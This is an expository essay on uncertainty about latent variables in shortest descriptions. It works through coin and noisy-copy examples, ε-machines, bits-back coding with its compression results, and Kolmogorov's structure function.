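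This description sums over the coins. Without the instructions that each program needs, its weight is 2^(−3.64), or 0.08. The description that names the 0.8 coin has a weight of 0.064, and the one that names the 0.2 coin has a weight of 0.016. These two weights also add up to 0.08.

By the identity, a description that names a value reaches the ideal length only if that value is certain. Otherwise, summing over the possible values saves bits. The instructions for summing may take more bits than the summing saves, so in a world of three flips the shortest program might still name a coin. In a larger world, the saving can exceed the length of the instructions. For example, a million-bit original with ten noisy copies would have about 1,500 positions where the copies tie, and each tie adds a full bit to any description that states the original.

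The hidden variables may therefore be missing from the shortest description of a state and appear only in slightly longer ones. The rule for reading off the coin returns nothing for the summing program, which has as much weight as the two coin-naming programs combined. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 are therefore the coins' shares of the total weight of only the programs that name a coin.

The summing program is still related to the variable, because it computes the probability of each coin without ever selecting one. If it updates its numbers once more after the third flip, its memory holds those probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

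### Ignorance of the state itself

Most everyday uncertainty instead comes from not knowing the state. In *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asks the researcher John Wentworth how anyone in a deterministic world could be uncertain about anything. Wentworth answers with the example of a table of perfectly elastic billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles any error in the angle of a ball's path. An error of a billionth of a radian grows to about one radian in 30 collisions, and an observer soon has no idea where the balls are.

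Chaos amplifies an error but doesn't create one, so Filan asks where the first error comes from. Wentworth answers that rulers and eyes can't detect a shift of a nanometre. Filan then raises the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he accepts. On that view, two different initial states always evolve into two different later states, so physics never merges them. Wentworth replies that the merging happens between the state and the observation, because many arrangements of the balls look the same to the observer.

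Filan objects that he is also a physical system, and that in a chaotic world his own later state should depend on very fine details of the balls' starting positions. Wentworth agrees, but says this dependence doesn't amount to a good measurement. He describes a system in which the first ten binary digits of the state depend on one more digit of the starting state at each step. After about a hundred steps, those ten digits depend on roughly a hundred starting digits, but they can't hold all the information in them. A person is also made of far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, so their state can't encode all of the rest unless it has an extremely simple structure.

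Other work finds limits of this kind without relying on chaos or crude instruments. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves impossibility results for physical devices that observe, predict or recollect, whatever the laws of physics are. These results refute, in a limited sense, Laplace's claim that sufficient knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction, even in a classical universe without chaos. *The limits of knowledge in classical physics resemble the quantum uncertainty relation* (2025) derives bounds on what anyone can learn about a classical system, but only tentatively conjectures that they hold in full generality. Chen and Tumulka (2024), in *Typical Quantum States of the Universe are Observationally Indistinguishable*, show that if the universe's quantum state is typical of a large space of possible states, no observation could narrow it down significantly.

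All these results limit what an observer can find out about the state. In the argument about latent variables, we assume that she already knows the whole state. Her uncertainty about the positions of billiard balls would disappear if she knew each one exactly, but she still could not resolve the ties after seeing every bit of the ten noisy copies.

Unlimited computing power wouldn't break the ties. It would let someone examine every program and so remove any uncertainty about which ones print the state, but two originals would still have equal weight, and no further computation would favor one over the other.

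### What the uncertainty is about

The billiard balls have positions, and the observer is uncertain because she doesn't know them. But if nothing in the state determines the value of a latent variable, there may be nothing left to be uncertain about.

The uncertainty about which coin was flipped doesn't fit the usual labels well. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance in the process itself, and epistemic if it comes from ignorance that more data would reduce. The uncertainty about the coin looks epistemic because more flips would reduce it, but a world of three flips contains no others. In machine learning, where the labels are applied to models' predictions, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can't express all the distinct quantities that interest researchers, and that this has made existing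 discussions incoherent.

Perhaps the uncertainty is about the process that produced the state. Someone picked one of the two coins, and the three results don't show which. On this answer, the person who knew the whole state still didn't know everything, because she didn't know which process had produced it.

That is true of the coin story, but only because the story includes a person and a coin that the "world" of three results leaves out, whereas a complete universe state leaves nothing out. To keep the answer, we would have to add that some program actually produced the universe and that we are uncertain which one. The weights don't support that claim, because we can calculate them for any string, however it came about.

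Another possibility is that the uncertainty is about further data. After two heads, the probability of 0.94 for the 0.8 coin made heads on the third flip about 76% likely, and a person could have bet on that. After the third flip, the probability for that coin is 0.8, which makes heads on a fourth flip 68% likely, but this world contains no fourth flip, so nobody could ever settle the bet. The 68% could be a claim about what would have happened if the world had gone on longer, but the three results don't determine that, because they are compatible with either coin.

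The uncertainty may instead belong to the model alone. On this view, the figure of 0.72 bits depends only on the lengths of certain descriptions and would be the same if no coin had ever existed. Calling the value uncertain then means only that several values describe the state about equally well.

For some purposes, a person who knows every tree's height should throw the model away and use the heights. But even well compressed, the 400 heights take about 3,900 bits, while the centre and the spread take perhaps 20. Anyone who wants something short enough to remember or pass on has a reason to keep the model, and its centre is still uncertain by about 10 centimetres when all the heights are known.

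Uncertainty about a latent value resembles vagueness. Someone who has counted every hair on a man's head can still be unsure whether to call him bald, and a recount won't help. She is unsure how to apply a description, and there may be no undiscovered fact about the man that would settle it. But code lengths measure the uncertainty about a latent value exactly, at least for a given language, while ordinary vague words have no comparable measure.

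Of these answers, the one that places the uncertainty in the model assumes the least, and the derivation of the excess length doesn't need any of the others. Under this answer, the uncertainty is less like ordinary ignorance than the word suggests. Anyone who claims that the variable has a true value that can't be learned from the state needs an argument that the variable is real as well as useful for compression.

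## How much uncertainty can a near-shortest description leave?

Ten noisy copies leave less than 3 bits of uncertainty about their 1,000-bit original, while two copies leave about 258 bits. A general limit applies to both cases. If a description of the state is c bits longer than the shortest one, someone who has the state needs at most about c more bits to specify the description's hidden values. How close a variable's uncertainty comes to this limit depends mostly on how much of the state the variable helps to describe.

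### Counting the near-shortest programs

The limit follows from the coding theorem. All the programs that print x have a total weight of at most some constant times 2^(−K(x)), and each program of length K(x) + c has a weight of 2^(−K(x)−c). If N programs of that length print x, then

N × 2^(−K(x)−c) ≤ constant × 2^(−K(x)), so N ≤ constant × 2^c.

For c = 10, this bound is about 1,000 times the constant. For c = 0, it equals the constant, so the number of shortest programs has an upper limit that doesn't depend on x.

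A state can't have more programs than this because whenever many programs of the same length print the same output, a shorter program prints it too. The key step, given in *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026), is that if k programs of n bits print x, then so does some program of n − log k bits, plus a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes how to construct the shorter program. A machine adds up the weights of the programs that have halted with each output. Whenever an output's total reaches a new power of 1/2, say (1/2)^m, the machine reserves a codeword of m + 1 bits for that output.

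Eight 100-bit programs for x, for example, have a combined weight of 2^(−97), so x gets a codeword of 98 bits. The codewords reserved for each string x never weigh more in total than the programs that print x, so by Kraft's inequality they all fit in one prefix-free code. The universal machine can simulate a machine that decodes these codewords using a fixed number of extra bits, so K(x) is at most 98 plus that number. If far more than 2^c programs for x had length K(x) + c, the same construction would produce a program for x shorter than K(x), which is impossible.

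*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves a sharper result. For every n ≥ K(x), the logarithm of the number of n-bit programs that print x is n − K(x, n), up to a constant. By the chain rule, the number of these programs with length K(x) + c is 2^c divided by a factor that grows only a little faster than c.

The proof that there are this *many* programs relies on padding. A machine reads a shortest program for the pair (x, n), then reads and ignores filler bits until it has read n bits in all. Each filler gives a different program. Even a state whose hidden variables are certain therefore has nearly 2^c programs of length K(x) + c, most of which may differ only in bits the machine ignores. The number of programs is only an upper bound on the number of hidden values.

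Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, calls the shortest programs for x elegant and concludes that elegant or nearly elegant programs are "essentially unique", because any of them can easily be obtained from any other. This is right if "nearly" means within a few bits, but for descriptions 258 bits longer than the shortest, the same count allows about 2^258 programs.

### From programs to values

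Suppose two friends both have x, and one wants to tell the other which of the programs of length K(x) + c that print x she has chosen. She sends the program's length and a position in a list. Her friend runs all programs of that length in parallel, lists the ones that print x in the order they halt, and stops at the given position. The list has at most about 2^c entries, so the position takes about c bits. The length takes a number of bits proportional to log K(x), if c is at most K(x).

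The friend then applies the rule for reading the variable's value off the program. For any value v in that program,

K(v|x) ≤ c + O(log K(x)),

where the last term, which also covers the fixed length of the reading rule, grows no faster than the logarithm of K(x).

At c = 0 only the logarithmic term remains, which is around 30 bits if K(x) is a million and the length is written in a simple self-delimiting code. The friend needs these bits because she can't compute K(x) from x. If she also had K(x), she could run all programs of that length until one printed x. Grünwald and Vitányi show that finding the shortest program x* from an n-bit string x can take log n − log log n bits of extra information, up to a constant, or about 16 bits when n is a million. So no proof could remove the logarithmic term altogether.

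These bits measure how hard it is to find the shortest program, and unlimited computing power would supply them. They don't reflect any difference between programs in the variable's value, and a state with a single shortest program may still require them.

The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the uncertainty. A program with 100 useless bits has an excess length of 100 bits, but the hidden values in it could still be certain. An ideal two-part description, however, exceeds the shortest length by exactly the improbability of the value it states, so for such descriptions the limit is a good guide to the actual uncertainty.

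### Parameters that the whole state shares

Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. A program that specifies a bias of 0.60 needs about 971 bits to encode the record. Any other bias requires more bits, and the table shows how many more for records of several lengths, each with 60% heads.

| Flips | Bias stated as 0.61 | Bias stated as 0.65 | Bias stated as 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 2.9 |
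| 1,000 | 0.30 | 7.8 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 78 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 777 | 2,905 |

After 1,000 flips, 0.61 has about four-fifths of the weight of 0.60, while 0.65 has less than half a percent. The extra description length per flip from using the wrong bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small errors it grows roughly as the square of the error, so an error of 0.05 adds about 25 times as many bits as an error of 0.01. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* uses a square law of this kind to prove a version of the law of large numbers. Records whose share of heads is far from one half are compressible, and few records are compressible, so few records have such a share.

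These figures leave out the bits needed to state the bias. A program can write 0.60 as 3/5, which probably takes a few bits less than writing 0.61 as 61/100. After 1,000 flips, that difference outweighs the 0.3 bits in the table, but it doesn't grow with the record, so after 100,000 flips it is small compared with 30 bits.

If the program can state the bias only in whole percentages, and each takes the same number of bits, about 2.7 bits of uncertainty remain after 1,000 flips, 0.9 bits after 10,000, and practically none after 100,000. If the program can state the bias more finely, quadrupling the number of flips determines about one more binary digit, and the later digits remain uncertain.

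The temperature of a gas behaves in the same way. In a gas at equilibrium in a container at rest, each of the three components of a molecule's velocity follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance proportional to the temperature. The velocities of N molecules therefore give 3N independent numbers for estimating that variance. An estimate of a variance from m such numbers has a relative standard error of √(2/m), so the relative uncertainty in the temperature is √(2/(3N)).

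For 600 molecules at 300 kelvin, this is 3.3%, or 10 kelvin. For 10^22 molecules, it is about 8 parts in a trillion, or 2.4 billionths of a kelvin. If a program used a temperature one part in a million too high for the larger gas, it would need about 10 billion extra bits to describe the velocities.

### Hidden values that only a few observations depend on

Every flip of the coin is evidence about its bias. In the noisy-copies world, however, each bit of the original affects only one bit in each copy, so two copies provide only two observations of each hidden bit.

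On average the two copies agree at 820 of the 1,000 positions and disagree at 180. Where they disagree, the original bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so these positions contribute 180 bits of uncertainty. Where they agree, there is a 1 in 82 chance that both copies flipped the original bit. This adds 0.095 bits of uncertainty per position, or 78 bits over the 820 positions, which brings the total to 258 bits.

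The description lengths confirm this. Stating the original and then both lists of flips takes 1,938 bits, while stating the first copy and then its differences from the second takes 1,680. The difference is 258 bits, as the excess-length identity requires. This difference equals the excess because the second method reaches the ideal length when there are two copies. With three copies, the second method takes about 91 bits more than the ideal because it predicts the third copy from the first alone.

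Further copies reduce the uncertainty quickly, to 138 bits with three, 78 with four and 2.7 with ten.

A description that states the *true* original typically takes 1,938 bits, but stating some other originals takes fewer. The most likely originals match both copies wherever they agree and follow either copy elsewhere. There are 2^180 of these, and each gives a description of about 1,875 bits. The true original usually takes about 63 bits more because it differs from both copies at around ten positions. Someone who picked an original that gave the shortest description would almost certainly pick a wrong one, even if a true original exists.

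Longer strings don't reduce the uncertainty about the original, which grows to 258,000 bits for a million-bit original with two copies. They do allow a more precise estimate of the flip rate, because every position provides evidence about it. If both copies share one rate below a half, the proportion of disagreements determines it to within about 0.008 for the 1,000-bit strings and about 0.0002 for the million-bit ones. Similarly, if the two coins from the earlier example were used for a million separate picks, each followed by three flips, the records would reveal the two biases very precisely but leave about 410,000 bits of uncertainty about which coin was picked each time.

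The 258 bits depend on the assumption that both copies have the same flip rate. If a program may give each copy its own rate, two copies aren't enough to distinguish rates of 0.1 and 0.1 from rates of 0 and 0.18, because both pairs of rates imply disagreement at 18% of positions. The program with rates of 0 and 0.18 is the one that uses the first copy as a template. It treats that copy as identical to the original, so it leaves no uncertainty about the original. A third copy would separate the two hypotheses, because the template program would predict more disagreement between the second and third copies than actually occurs.

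### Hidden states that change over time

A hidden Markov process combines fixed parameters with hidden values that keep changing. A machine with a set of internal states prints a symbol at each step and moves to a state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. In *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010) call the observer synchronized once she knows exactly which state the machine is in. They show that whether she can synchronize depends on her model as well as on the process.

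In one standard example, the Even Process, the machine has states A and B. From A it prints 0 and stays, or prints 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B it always prints 1 and returns to A. Wieczyński (2026) points out in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* that a 0 reveals that the machine is in A, and a 0 followed by a 1 reveals that it is in B. A run of 1s alone doesn't reveal the state, but only about one record in 1,000 has no 0 in its first 20 symbols. After the first 0, the observer can track the state indefinitely, because the current state and the printed symbol together determine the next state. A machine with this property is called unifilar. With the complete record, the observer can also work backwards from the first 0 to recover the earlier states.

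Some unifilar machines never reveal their state with certainty. Suppose a machine alternates between a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 and one that lands heads with probability 0.2. The only unknown is which coin came first. Either order can produce any finite record, so no such record rules either out, but ten flips typically favour the true order by about 4,000 to 1. As with the coin's bias, every flip gives evidence about the order.

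These machines belong to a class called ε-machines. Ay and Crutchfield (2004), in *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources*, explain how to construct their states by grouping past records that give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Each group is a causal state, and the ε-machine consists of these states and the transitions between them. It predicts the process as well as any model can, and no other unifilar machine for the process has fewer states. Wieczyński reviews results on ε-machines with finitely many states. In some of these machines, a finite record can identify the state exactly. In the rest, the observer's uncertainty about the state still tends to zero, falling exponentially on average.

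The output can identify the machine as well as its state. For ε-machines whose output can reveal their state exactly, Wieczyński proves that the probabilities of all words up to some finite length determine the whole machine, apart from the names of its states. A length of six symbols is enough to tell whether two machines are the same if, in each of them, as in the Even Process, every state has an identifying word of at most two symbols and the states differ in their probabilities for the next symbol. In a family of machines whose state is the last ten symbols, his bound is 22 symbols, while a classical formula based on the number of states gives 2,047. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but a single finite record can only supply estimates.

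A wasteful model can also create uncertainty about a state. For example, a model of a fair coin could have two states that behave identically, so no output would distinguish them. Ay and Crutchfield show how to merge such states without changing the processes that a generator can produce. A short program would be unlikely to contain the distinction, because stating it takes bits without saving any elsewhere.

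A state can be hidden from someone who sees only past output and still not be uncertain given the complete record. Ay and Crutchfield describe a trivial generator that works for any process. Its internal state is the entire future output, which the machine reads out. Nobody could infer that state from the past alone, but someone with the complete record would know it exactly.

Still, for some generators, even the complete record doesn't determine the state. One example has two states, A and B. From A it always prints 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B it either prints 1 and stays or prints 0 and returns to A, with equal probability. This generator isn't unifilar, because after printing a 1 from A it could be in either state. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) notes that with generators of this kind, even an infinitely long past may leave several states possible.

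Suppose the record contains a 0, four 1s and another 0. After the first 0 the machine was in A, and just before the second it was in B, so it moved to B on one of the four 1s. The four possible histories are equally likely, each with probability 1/32, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Nothing later in the record can reduce it, since the second 0 returns the machine to A whichever history occurred. Averaged over runs of 1s of all lengths, the uncertainty is about 0.32 bits per printed symbol, so a record of a million symbols leaves roughly 320,000 bits of uncertainty about the sequence of states.

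For the same process, anyone can work out the ε-machine's state from the record. If k 1s have followed the latest 0, the generator is in B with probability k/(k+1), so the next symbol is a 0 with half that probability. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the probability of a 0 is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8. It is different for every k, so each count is a separate causal state, and the ε-machine needs infinitely many states. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) calls a process irreducibly nonunifilar if it has a finite generator but no finite unifilar machine can predict it.

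Ay and Crutchfield suggest that the ε-machine, or some generalisation of it, might be the preferred minimal representation of a process, which would make the choice of hidden variables less arbitrary than it first appears. But, as Wieczyński emphasises, the ε-machine is guaranteed to be minimal only among unifilar machines. Someone who wanted the fewest states would choose the two-state generator here, even though its states are uncertain.

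Although the ε-machine has infinitely many states, a program for it can be quite short, because it needs only a counter and the formula k/(2(k+1)). This program encodes the record at about 0.68 bits per symbol. A program that also states the path through A and B needs a full bit per symbol, because the generator chooses between two equally likely options at every step. The difference is the same 0.32 bits per symbol. For a long record, the shorter description therefore uses the count of 1s and does not specify when the machine moved from A to B.

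## Can the bits spent on naming an uncertain variable be recovered?

A description that states a hidden value is longer than the ideal by the negative base-2 log of that value's probability given the data. For the two noisy copies, the excess averaged 258 bits. A sender who has another message to transmit can recover these bits by using part of that message to select among the plausible values, so that the stated value also encodes that part. Information theorists call this technique bits-back coding.

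### How one bit comes back

Suppose someone picks one of two bags with equal probability and draws a ball from it. In the left bag, half the balls are red, a quarter are green and a quarter are blue. The right bag is the same except that it has yellow balls instead of red ones. The data are the ball's colour, and the latent variable is the bag.

A sender can name the bag with one bit, 0 for left and 1 for right. She can then name the colour with 0 for red or yellow, 10 for green and 11 for blue. If the ball is green, this takes 3 bits whichever bag she names. But a green ball has a probability of 1/4 overall, so the ideal length is 2 bits. The colour leaves the two bags equally probable, so naming one wastes one bit.

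Now suppose she also has to send the bits 10110, which have nothing to do with the ball.

1. She takes the first of these bits, a 1, and lets it choose the right bag.
2. She sends 1 for the right bag and 10 for green.
3. She sends the other four bits, 0110.

The receiver gets 1100110 and decodes the right bag and a green ball. He knows that green makes both bags equally probable, so the sender must have used one bit of the other message to choose between them. The right bag means that bit was a 1. He puts it in front of the remaining 0110 and has the whole message. The seven bits carried the colour and the five bits of the other message, so the colour took 2 bits net.

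A red ball can only have come from the left bag, so the sender has no choice about which bag to name. She recovers no bits, but her 2-bit description is already ideal.

The same steps work for any posterior, the probability distribution over the latent values given the data. If three values have posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the sender gives them the codewords 0, 10 and 11. She reads the other message until she has a complete codeword, and states the corresponding value. As long as the other message looks like fair coin tosses, she picks each value with its posterior probability. Picking v uses −log P(v|x) bits of the other message, and the receiver recovers all of them. The net cost is therefore

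−log P(v) − log P(x|v) + log P(v|x) = −log P(x),

because P(v) × P(x|v) equals P(x) × P(v|x). This holds for every value, as well as on average, because a less likely value makes the description longer but also carries more of the other message.

### Borrowed bits and noisy weights

Chris Wallace of Monash University encountered the problem in Snob, a program that sorts things into classes by minimising the length of a message about them. The 1968 version stated one definite class for each thing. Wallace and Dowe (2000), in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions*, explain that this distorts the classes when they overlap. For example, if two equally large groups have normally distributed measurements with means 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 1, assigning each thing to its likelier group makes the means appear 2.33 units apart and the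 standard deviation only 0.80. According to Monash University's *Mixtures*, if the classes are close enough, no amount of data lets a program of this kind tell them apart.

Wallace's solution was to use the next bit of the message to choose the class. Wallace (1991) calls this "a novel coding trick" in *Classification by minimum-message-length inference*. Honkela and Valpola (2004) date the scheme to 1990 in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, but lecture notes from Monash University (2005) cite a 1986 conference paper as the first description.

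The name "bits back" comes from Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, which applied the idea to neural networks. In their scheme, the sender has a probability distribution for each weight in a trained network. She uses random bits to pick a precise value for each weight from its distribution, then sends these values and the network's remaining errors. The receiver uses them to reconstruct the correct outputs, then runs the same learning algorithm to get the same distributions. He can then work out which random bits picked the values.

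A more precise weight takes more bits to send, but the net number of bits stays the same because each additional binary digit uses one more random bit that the receiver recovers. The same is true of the coin that landed heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. If the possible biases are whole percentages, all equally likely beforehand, stating one takes about 6.6 bits, of which the receiver recovers about 2.7. If they are tenths of a percent, stating one takes about 10 bits, of which the receiver recovers about 6. Either way, stating the bias takes a net of about 4 bits.

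### A reason for the weights

Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, consider a sender who can describe the same data with any of several codes. If two codes are equally short, the choice between them should save her one bit. In general, her net description length is the average length of the codes she picks minus the entropy of her choice. This has the same form as the free energy of a physical system, with code length in place of energy. The net length is smallest when she picks each code with probability proportional to 2^(−length), which physicists call a Boltzmann distribution.

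If the codes are 100 and 101 bits long, for instance, she should pick the shorter code two-thirds of the time. Her descriptions then average 100.33 bits and carry 0.92 bits of the other message, so their net length is 99.42 bits. Frey and Hinton likewise show in *Efficient stochastic source coding* that choosing at random can be more efficient than always picking the shortest codeword.

Solomonoff weights follow the same rule. The formal link between lengths and probabilities gave no reason to prefer these weights to adopting the value in the shortest program. Bits-back coding does give a reason, because no other way of choosing among the programs that print a state has a shorter net code length. This argument concerns only code lengths, so it doesn't require believing that one of those programs produced the world. Nobody could carry out the scheme for all programs, since the receiver would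 have to know the weight of every program that prints the state. Even if someone could, the coding theorem limits the saving below K(x) to a fixed number of bits.

### When the posterior is only approximate

In a realistic model, the true posterior is usually too hard to compute. The sender and receiver then have to agree on a substitute, q, that both can compute from the data. Putting q in place of the posterior in the net cost gives, on average,

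net cost = −log P(x) + D(q, posterior),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the true posterior. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

In the example of the two noisy copies, suppose the sender picks an original that matches both copies wherever they agree and uses the other message to set the bits at the 180 positions where they disagree. This ignores the 1 in 82 chance, at each of the other 820 positions, that the original bit was flipped in both copies. The loss is the divergence, 820 × log(82/81), or about 15 bits.

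| How the sender picks the original | Bits sent | Bits returned | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the likeliest originals, by a fixed rule | 1,875 | 0 | 1,875 |
| Copies where they agree, other message elsewhere | 1,875 | 180 | 1,695 |
| From the true posterior (on average) | 1,938 | 258 | 1,680 |

Sampling from the true posterior produces the longest description and the lowest net cost.

Statisticians call log P(x) the evidence for a model. The negative of the net message length can't exceed log P(x), so they call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Variational methods fit q by raising this bound, which also shortens the bits-back message. Honkela and Valpola describe the divergence as both the misfit of the approximation and the excess length of the code.

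They also point out that the exact evidence can favour models with internal symmetries that a practical approximation doesn't use. Suppose a model has two settings that fit equally well, one being the other with its 0s and 1s swapped. If q covers only one of them, the message is one bit longer than necessary. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of the method meant to reduce the loss from approximate posteriors.

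### Compressing images in 2019

Someone who wants to compress a set of images may have no other message to send. In his 1997 thesis, Brendan Frey used the already encoded images as the other message when encoding the next one. The receiver decodes the last image first and recovers the bits that encode the one before it. This requires a code that returns symbols in the reverse of their encoding order. Arithmetic coding, the standard method, returns them in the original order, and Frey's workaround added 2 to 32 bits per step.

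Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, avoided this overhead by using asymmetric numeral systems, a newer code in which the last item encoded is the first decoded. Their model was a variational autoencoder, which has two neural networks. One turns a list of hidden numbers into probabilities for the pixels, and the other computes an approximate posterior for those numbers from the image. They trained the model on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and compressed the test images. The table gives the results in bits per pixel.

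| Test images | Uncompressed | Negative ELBO | Bits back | bz2 | gzip | WebP | PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Greyscale | 8 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.64 | 2.10 | 2.79 |

The main result is the close match between the negative ELBO and the bits-back rate, which confirms that a working program can recover nearly all the bits that are recoverable in theory. The advantage over other compressors is less impressive. It is under 1% against bz2 for greyscale images, and the compressed sizes exclude the networks, which the receiver needs. The networks for the black-and-white images have about 170,000 weights, which at 32 bits each would take more than three times as many bits as all 10,000 compressed test images. Townsend and colleagues suggest spreading those bits over a much larger collection of images.

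There is no earlier image to supply bits for the first one, so the process needed about 400 bits to start, more than twice the roughly 150 bits an average black-and-white image took.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Later work adapted the method to stronger models. In *Bit-Swap*, Kingma, Abbeel and Ho (2019) extended it to models with several layers of latent variables. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) combines it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the combined method uses 2.37 bits per colour value, compared with 2.71 for the best earlier method the paper considers.

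Bits-back coding is still unattractive for single images because it needs initial bits to start. *Proteus* (2026), a study of compression for laser-scanner data, concludes that the method suits only whole datasets unless another mechanism supplies those bits.

*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes latent variable models with bits-back coding as one of the two main neural approaches to lossless compression. The other approach predicts each symbol from the ones before it and, like the program that summed over the two coins, never encodes a latent value. The top two entries in a leading text-compression benchmark are variants of CMIX and NNCP, and NNCP uses this second approach.

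Bits-back coding has a clearer advantage for data without an order. A computer has to store a set of 1,000 different items in one of about 2^8529 orders, and since the order doesn't matter, the choice of order can carry about 8,529 bits of other data. *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) applies this to the identification numbers in search databases, treating the order as a latent variable whose posterior is known exactly. *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes a related method, shuffle coding, as the state of the art for unordered data.

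### What the returned bits measure

A set has no true order, yet uncertainty about its order lets a sender recover 8,529 bits. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) has a similar example, in which rotating a model's weights makes no difference, so a sender can encode a randomly rotated version. Recovering bits therefore can't show that a latent variable has a true but unknown value. In the story of the bags, someone did draw the ball from one particular bag, but the sender named the right-hand bag because an unrelated message began with a 1. She would have named it even if the ball had come from the left-hand bag.

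The number of returned bits exactly measures the remaining uncertainty, but only relative to a model. If both people had believed beforehand that the right bag was three times as likely as the left, a green ball would have returned 0.81 bits on average instead of 1.

A description of a complete universe state has no separate message to send with it, but one part of the state can serve as the message when another part is encoded. Suppose a world contains the two noisy copies and an unrelated random string of 1,000 bits. A program that states an original, lists the flips and then prints the string takes about 2,938 bits. A bits-back program can use about 258 bits of the string to choose the original, which reduces the total to about 2,680 bits plus some fixed instructions.

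Such a program specifies a definite original and is still close to the ideal length. Naming an uncertain value therefore lengthens a description only if the value carries no other information. But the original it specifies depends partly on a string unrelated to the copies. A program that read the string backwards would be almost exactly as short and would usually specify a different original.

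## Which part of a description is structure and which is noise?

In the coin records and the noisy copies, we knew which bits were noise because we knew how the data was made. We don't have that information for a universe state. In 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise in a single string without assuming anything about its source. His only written record of the idea is a short abstract, and other mathematicians later developed it into a field called algorithmic statistics.

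### Models as sets of strings

In algorithmic statistics, a model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. The hypothesis that someone flipped a fair coin 1,000 times, for example, becomes the set of all 1,000-bit strings. A two-part description first specifies the set, which takes K(S) bits, and then gives the position of x in an ordered list of the set's members. If the set has |S| members, the position takes log |S| bits, so

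K(x) ≤ K(S) + log |S|, up to a constant.

The set is meant to hold the structure, and the position within the set is meant to hold the noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, compare this to describing a series of astronomical observations by giving the laws of gravity and then the particular settings of those observations.

Suppose x is a record of 1,000 flips with 600 ones and no other pattern. The table compares four models of x and leaves out the fixed instructions that every program needs. In the third row, 60 of the first 100 bits are ones.

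| Model | Bits for the set | Bits for the position of x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
| Those with 600 ones | 28 | 966 | 994 |
| Those with 600 ones that also share x's first 100 bits | 125 | 869 | 994 |
| Only x | 994 | 0 | 994 |

Stating the number of ones takes about 10 bits. Only about one 1,000-bit string in 22 billion has exactly 600 ones, so stating the count shortens the string's position in the set by 34 bits, for a net saving of 24. Copying the string's first 100 bits into the description of the set saves nothing, because it lengthens that description by as much as it shortens the position.

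We can easily move bits into the model. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) explain in *Algorithmic statistics* that we can cut the ordered list of a set's members into 2^s equal pieces and use the piece that contains x as the new model. Specifying the piece takes s more bits, and finding x within it takes s fewer. We can't always move bits out of the model without making the total description longer. Among models with the same total length, the simplest set is therefore the most informative.

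A set S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x if its two-part description of x is about as long as the shortest description of x, so that K(S) + log |S| is about K(x). The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. For this record, it is the set of strings with 600 ones, so 28 bits of the description are structure and 966 bits are noise.

The absence of any other pattern matters because a string of 600 ones followed by 400 zeros belongs to the same set, but a very short program can print it. Its minimal sufficient statistic is the set containing only that string, so none of its description is noise.

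The saving of 24 bits is also rather small. Most theorems in this field hold only to within some multiple of log n bits for an n-bit string, and log n is 10 bits here. In a record of a million flips with 600,000 ones, stating the number of ones would save about 29,000 bits.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov considered what happens as we allow more complex models. His structure function is

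h_x(α) = the smallest log |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For the record with 600 ones, h_x(α) is about 1,000 at α = 18 and 966 at α = 28. It then falls by one bit for every extra bit of model, reaching zero at α = 994. The sum α + h_x(α) can't drop below K(x) by more than a constant, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the model at the smallest α where the sum gets down to K(x).

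In his abstract, Kolmogorov calls a string without a simple definition random in a "negative" sense. It is random in a positive sense if the structure function starts to fall by one bit for each bit added to α while α is still fairly small, as it does here. Vereshchagin and Vitányi say that models simpler than the minimal sufficient statistic underfit because they miss some of the structure. More complex models overfit because their extra bits describe noise.

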